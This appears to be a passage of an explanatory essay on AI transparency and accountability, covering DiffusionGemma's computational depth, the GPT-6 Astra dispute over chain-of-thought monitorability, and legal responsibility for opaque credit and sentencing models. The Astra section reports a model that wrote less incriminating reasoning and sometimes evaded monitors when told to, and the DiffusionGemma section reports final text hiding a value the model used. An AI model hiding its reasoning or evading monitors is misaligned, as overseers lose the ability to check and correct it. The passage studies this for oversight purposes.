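People can sometimes follow a model even when its depth is high. Google's DiffusionGemma generates a whole block of text at once, starting with random tokens and revising all of them up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens.

Since these blends are not text, a strict count treats all 48 revisions as a single stretch of unread computation. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put DiffusionGemma's depth by this count at 608,016, 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the model Google adapted to make it. If people can read what passes between revisions, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

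To see which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed the information about every token to which the model gave a probability below 3%. The model didn't need that information, since it did just as well without it on tests of mathematics, coding and science. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled tokens at or near the same position in the finished text, so the model was mostly passing on predictions of its own wording. In tests, a monitor could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's finished reasoning and answers as from Gemma 4's.

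The finished text can still mislead readers about how the model reached an answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving reasons. It wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, the model wrote a 3, used it to calculate the next numbers in a sequence, and then replaced it with the word "Gold", as the instructions required. The final text omits the 3, although the model needed it for the calculation.

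Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. They doubt that decoding internal activity can replace readable text, especially as models get larger. For this model the lower figure seems more informative, because Engels and colleagues tested what the blends contained. But they could run those tests only on a trained model, and they warn that a different design or heavier training on results alone might make the blends much harder to read. A developer choosing a design therefore cannot assume that its blends will be as readable as DiffusionGemma's.

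### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article cited an anonymous source who said Astra used recurrent depth, which improved its performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

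Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the reporting was confused and that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Raschka thinks it very probably uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also be consistent with adding more ordinary layers. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited their use of looping to keep the reasoning readable.

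The reply is partly reassuring. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could not do much in one pass, so, as Hashim explains, a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. The reply also rules out anything like the 500 unread rounds in the table above. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. To use invented figures, if GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000, the previous model 7,000 and Astra 19,000, Pachocki's statement would be true, but depth would still have risen 2.7 times in one release. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold rise possible, which would normally take about three and a half to five and a half years at 22% a year.

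Depth also sets only an upper limit on the number of steps. A better-trained model can do more with the same number of steps, so Astra could reason far more than GPT-4 without writing anything down, even at a similar depth. Greenblatt thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard. This worry is reasonable because there is no obvious number of loops at which to stop. But the computation each loop requires may provide some limit. Nanbeige's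 developers stopped at two loops because a third improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

TNW pointed out that people on the two sides had worked together on the 2025 position paper. Pachocki co-wrote it with a group that included researchers from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked at the time of the dispute. They had agreed that developers should weigh readability against capability, but their recommendation left open how much readability a developer could give up.

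### Architecture or general capability

OpenAI's tests confirmed that Astra's written reasoning had become less informative. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, states that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

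OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if flagging relied partly on reading the chain of thought, less informative reasoning could explain some of the drop.

Pachocki accepted that written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring, but gave reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka agrees that looping is probably not the main cause. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar results, and Raschka doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. But shorter reasoning does not seem to be the whole explanation. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits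 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than Sol "across most output token lengths".

In November, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), with Pachocki as one of its advisers. The study used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models solved problems better without written reasoning when they had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. (A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.) Some changes of architecture also helped. Training by reward and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its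 written reasoning. Wang and colleagues admit that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The study partly supports both sides. Readability would probably decline even if every developer kept to standard transformers, as Pachocki said, but architecture can speed up the decline, as the critics feared. The study does not settle how much each contributed in Astra's case. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and what it can later do without written reasoning. This correlation cannot separate the effects of perplexity and architecture if models with lower perplexity also tend to be deeper. A better test would train a looped and an ordinary model to the same perplexity and compare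 how well they solve problems without written reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, shares OpenAI's assessment of the decline. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

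### The price of keeping reasoning readable

What developers can do about less readable reasoning depends on its cause. Avoiding looping looks fairly cheap. By the *SMELT* estimate, looping would save about $7 million to $18 million on a $100 million training run. That is a lot of money, but a developer could reasonably forgo it to keep one of the few ways of finding out why a model misbehaved. The case for looping would be much stronger if savings of 50–90% held up for the largest models. Avoiding the effect of lower perplexity is harder, since predicting text well is a large part of what makes a model capable. In *Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article in the law and policy publication *Lawfare*, the legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that AI's capabilities must not advance at the expense of its scrutability. Applied literally, this could rule out ordinary improvements as well as looping.

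Developers could instead use more computation when running a model to get more readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it needs some extra computation. Extra training may also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that makes its own answer easier to predict. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less informative after other training. But reasoning can help predict a model's answer without fully explaining why the model gave it.

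Outsiders can judge these choices only if developers disclose enough. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of outside evaluators, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Such samples would show what a model wrote but not how much it had computed beforehand. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth as well, so that regulators would at least know how much unread computation the design allows.

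## Who answers for a decision whose variables nobody chose

Reports to regulators may help prevent harm, but they do not settle who answers for harm that still occurs. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who would have repaid, partly because of a variable like *h*. The programmer can say that training set the weights, and the loan officer can say that nobody at the bank knows what the variable measures. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible in such a case. Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with narrower questions, such as what the lender must tell the applicant.

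### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who meets these conditions. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. (The manual can be unwritten. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.)

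Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn, because no manual can list what they will do. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since it was installed. The delay was also not a flaw in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias says that as programming methods develop, the programmer turns from a "coder", who writes every line and can correct it, into a "creator of software organisms".

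On this account, designers who use learning because they cannot list the relevant variables have given up some of the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. But they gave it up deliberately. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of a crash, and we still blame the driver for choosing to drink and drive. Matthias concedes part of this in his notes, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did on a particular day.

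His argument also fits some systems better than others. The lift keeps learning after installation. The loan model stops learning before the lender uses it, so the lender can test the same formula that will make the decisions. Matthias's point about knowledge still applies, because tests show how a network behaves but not what information it contains. His point about control is much weaker, since the lender can reject a formula that does badly.

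### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Courts face a similar problem in negligence cases, where people are normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Two British cases show how much foresight liability requires. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy was severely burned. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover made of asbestos and cement fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. Nobody at the time knew that the cover could react like this, so the employer was not liable.

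Most of Matthias's examples resemble the first case. A company that sells a lift system which learns by trial and error can foresee that some people will wait a long time, even though it cannot say who or when. Likewise, in the invented loan data of the first section, 72 of the 300 borrowers with an *h* above zero defaulted. A lender that refused everyone like them could therefore expect to turn away about 228 people who would have repaid for every 300 it refused. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because, as he correctly notes, it is no guarantee against errors. Negligence law, however, requires only a risk that a careful person would have taken into account.

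What is foreseeable also changes as people learn more. Before 2018, a hospital might have been surprised that a pneumonia network did worse on another hospital's X-rays. Since Zech and colleagues published that finding, a developer who doesn't test a network on X-rays from other hospitals can hardly call the errors unforeseeable.

Even after careful testing, some harms will still be ones that nobody had reason to expect, like the eruption in the vat. Perhaps nobody is to blame for these. But machines that do not learn also cause such harms, and there are familiar ways to deal with them. Insurance can pay for harm without anyone being at fault, and strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Matthias himself mentions insurance as a way for society to share the cost of accidents. His claim that no traditional concept of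 responsibility can close the gap therefore seems too strong, although some unexpected harms may be compensated without anyone being to blame.

### Kroll's reply

Foreseeable harm leads to liability for negligence only if someone failed to take reasonable care. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, looks for that failure in the decisions people make around a system. Someone chose its purpose, decided that a learned model was suitable, set the standard it had to meet and put it into use. They must have had some reason to think it was good enough, and they can be asked to explain it. Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, but he says that people who apply them to data without considering what the results should capture have made opacity "a choice, perhaps one born of laziness". He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

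Kroll rejects the excuse that the effects of such systems are unforeseeable, because he thinks it amounts to apologising for failures in advance. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and the law still punishes those who fall below the standard of their profession. A company can also foresee more by consulting more widely. Kroll suggests that fake news on social media may have been much more obvious in advance to activists and journalism scholars than to the programmers.

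This is a good reply to Matthias because it identifies people who had knowledge and control when it mattered. It also works even if nobody can read the model's variables. A bank can still record who approved the loan model, what tests they saw and which alternatives they rejected.

The weak point is the standard of care. Kroll says a mistake is malpractice only if a more responsible course of action would have avoided the harm, but he admits that what counts as responsible enough is "almost entirely unexplored". A doctor's conduct can be compared with that of other competent doctors. But if most lenders use models they cannot read and test them in the same few ways, a lender that does the same may meet the standard and still cause harm.

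One of Kroll's examples also suggests that readable variables matter more than he allows. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay, because clothing correlates with income. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But they first have to discover that the model uses clothes. This is easy if "clothing" is a column in a table. If the model works from video interviews, they would have to think of clothes and test for them, for instance by changing the clothes in a video and seeing whether the score changes. Reviewers would miss any variable they did not think to test for.

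### Four things accountability can require

Kroll shows that someone can usually answer for the decision to use a model, but an applicant might want more. "Accountability" can mean at least four things, which depend on readable variables to different degrees.

| Requirement | What it takes | Whether it needs readable variables |
|---|---|---|
| An answerable person | A record of who chose, tested and approved the model | No |
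| Reasons for the person affected | A true account of what counted against them | Not to list the inputs that mattered, but usually to justify the decision |
| A way to contest | Access to the data, and a reviewer with power to change the result | Not to dispute the data or the arithmetic, but usually to dispute a variable |
| A way to correct | Power to reverse a decision and to repair the model | Not to reverse one decision, but often to repair the model |

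An applicant can contest a lender's decision on several grounds. If the lender recorded the wrong debt, it can correct the figure and run the model again, even if the model is opaque. If the applicant suspects a fault in the software, an independent expert with full access can check by repeating the calculation. But to object that time at an address should not count against anyone, an applicant has to know that the model counted it against them.

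A bank manager can correct one decision by overruling the model and granting the loan, without understanding *h*. To prevent the same mistake for other people, somebody has to find out what caused it. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma effect from a readable pneumonia model by changing one term. Developers of an opaque network can retrain it on better data and test it again, but they may not know whether they have removed the pattern or only made it less visible in their tests.

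### The reasons a refused applicant receives

Applicant A, from the first section, has a weighted sum of 8 and a 24% predicted chance of default. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 15%, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 4.4.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles A to a statement of the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, explains this duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored. No particular number is required, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons. They can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants,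 and pick the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison.

The table applies both methods to A, using invented averages. Each "effect" is the amount by which the difference raises A's weighted sum.

| Input | Applicant A | Average of those who just passed | Effect | Average of all applicants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 40 | 45 | 1.5 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Debt ($1,000s) | 30 | 28 | 1.2 | 20 | 6.0 |
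| Months at address | 24 | 20 | 1.0 | 12 | 3.0 |

A's main problem is income when compared with people who barely passed, but debt when compared with all applicants. The cruder method in the first section, which set one input at a time to zero, put debt first and length of residence second. It would not list income at all, because setting A's income to zero makes the prediction worse for A. All three lists are true of the model, and they differ because each method compares A with something different. This hardly matters with three inputs, since the lender can list them all, but with 300 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of method could change every reason the applicant is given.

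The reasons also leave out the direction of each effect. The commentary says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". In this model two years was too long, but A would naturally assume it was too short, so a notice that follows the commentary's example could lead A to do the opposite of what would help.

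They also don't show what would have changed the result. The lender could find out exactly by rerunning the model with different inputs. A would have passed with a debt of $24,000 instead of $30,000, or an income of $52,000 instead of $40,000. A would also have passed if A had moved house last month, which is strange enough that a reviewer might question whether the variable belongs in the model.

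Neither a list of factors nor a rerun can justify the decision. If a long stay counts against A only as a sign that A can't afford to move, A could reply that they can afford to and simply like the house. But A can't make that argument without knowing what the variable is supposed to indicate, and the lender doesn't know either.

A large network makes it harder even to list the factors behind a decision. If a model works from every transaction in a bank account, the inputs are thousands of small payments, and no single payment is the reason for the decision. The lender has to describe a pattern across them, and can do so only as well as it understands the variable the network built.

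### Whether the US guidance on complex models still stands

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

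According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, the CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms for these notices and dozens of other documents.

The duty remains because it comes from the Act and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Both predate the circular and make no exception for opaque models, so a lender that cannot give A accurate reasons is still likely to be breaking the law. But the bureau's explicit statement to that effect is gone, along with its warning about post-hoc methods.

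In April 2026 the bureau finalised amendments to Regulation B, in force since July 21, that affect the rules on discrimination more than the duty to give reasons. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that they removed the provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

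This is a significant loss for opaque variables, because disparate impact concerns results, which a regulator can measure without knowing what *h* means. It is much harder to show that a lender intended to discriminate through a variable it cannot interpret. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

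Some states are adding their own duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). These duties would help an applicant whose recorded debt was wrong more than they would help A, whose data were all correct.

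### Two American cases about secret calculations

The best-known American court cases on automated decisions were about secrecy. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) explains why it matters to distinguish secrecy from two other kinds of opacity, a division that roughly matches Burrell's. A court can order a company to disclose a secret program, and it can call experts to explain a complicated one, but neither step is enough for a deep network whose reasoning nobody can put into terms people understand.

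Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating among other factors when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company's secrecy kept him from checking whether the score was accurate.

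The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in 2016. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score within certain limits, according to FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Judges may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence, and reports that contain a score must carry a written warning about its limitations, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017.

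The ruling makes the judge answerable and entitles the defendant to reasons for the sentence, but not for the score. Loomis could check the answers that went into COMPAS, but not how it combined them. This compromise would be reasonable if judges could use a score without relying on it, but it is hard to see how they would know whether they were relying on it. The trial judge said he would have given the same sentence anyway, which would mean the score was unnecessary. If the score did make a difference, Loomis spent longer in prison because of a calculation he could not examine.

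The Houston teachers' case ended differently. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. It compared the progress of each teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, and divided the result by its margin of error. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it cited low scores as a reason for ending contracts.

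SAS kept the calculation secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas notes that the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district admitted mistakes could happen and did not promptly correct the ones people found.

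A small recording error could change which group a teacher is placed in. Suppose a teacher's pupils fall 3.0 points short of the state average and the margin of error is 1.45. The score is −3.0/1.45, or −2.07, which is in the lowest group. If one wrongly recorded test result accounts for 0.2 of those points, the correct score is −2.8/1.45, or −1.93, which is outside that group.

Teachers facing dismissal had a constitutional right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error. In May 2017 the judge let their claim on this point go to trial and rejected their other claims. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, quotes his view that when an agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The district later settled.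 According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers in Houston.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the score in Wisconsin was supposed to be one factor among several, while in Houston it could be the stated reason for losing a job. The more a decision depends on a calculation, the stronger the case for letting the person affected check the calculation.

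Neither case was about opaque internal variables. COMPAS appears simple enough to follow once disclosed, and experts could probably have followed EVAAS with full access. The Houston teachers were unable to check whether their scores were "accurate", by which the judge meant that SAS had calculated them correctly from the right data using its own method. He treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question and sided with the district on it. An expert could check a fully disclosed neural network for accuracy in this narrow sense by rerunning it, even if nobody could say what its variables meant. A court that applied the same test might find such a network acceptable.

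### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the EU AI Act

The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone further in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, but the agency cited trade secrecy and resisted giving her more detail.

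The Court ruled in her favour in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It had to show any information it claimed was a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers. National law could not automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

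The judgment deals with secrecy, but it also covers opacity that remains after disclosure. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. Publishing all the weights of a neural network would therefore fail this test, although it would end any complaint about secrecy. The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest an automated decision, a right people cannot use effectively if they do not know the grounds for the decision.

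The duty may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. The lender could tell applicant A that the application would have passed with a debt of $24,000. A lender can work that out for any model it can rerun, even if it can't read any of the model's internal variables. The statement would be more useful than the words "length of residence", and unlike a post-hoc approximation it would be exactly true of the model. But A still wouldn't learn from it why the variable was a fair thing to consider. The Court did not decide what should happen when a company cannot explain the principles its model applies.

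The EU AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what the developer owes the organisation using the system. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. This is close to Kroll's position, since a developer that must write down the foreseeable risks will find it harder to say later that nobody could have known.

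Under Article 86, people significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It should matter most when an official makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR right mainly covers automated decisions. Neither article expressly requires readable internal variables. A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling A that the score was decisive, that debt, income and length of residence were the main factors, and how each one counted.

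Most lenders do not have to comply with Article 13 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter of the Act, which had a general starting date of August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and lenders may argue that it has no effect until the rules on those systems apply. A European applicant who wants an explanation today has a firmer basis in the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment.
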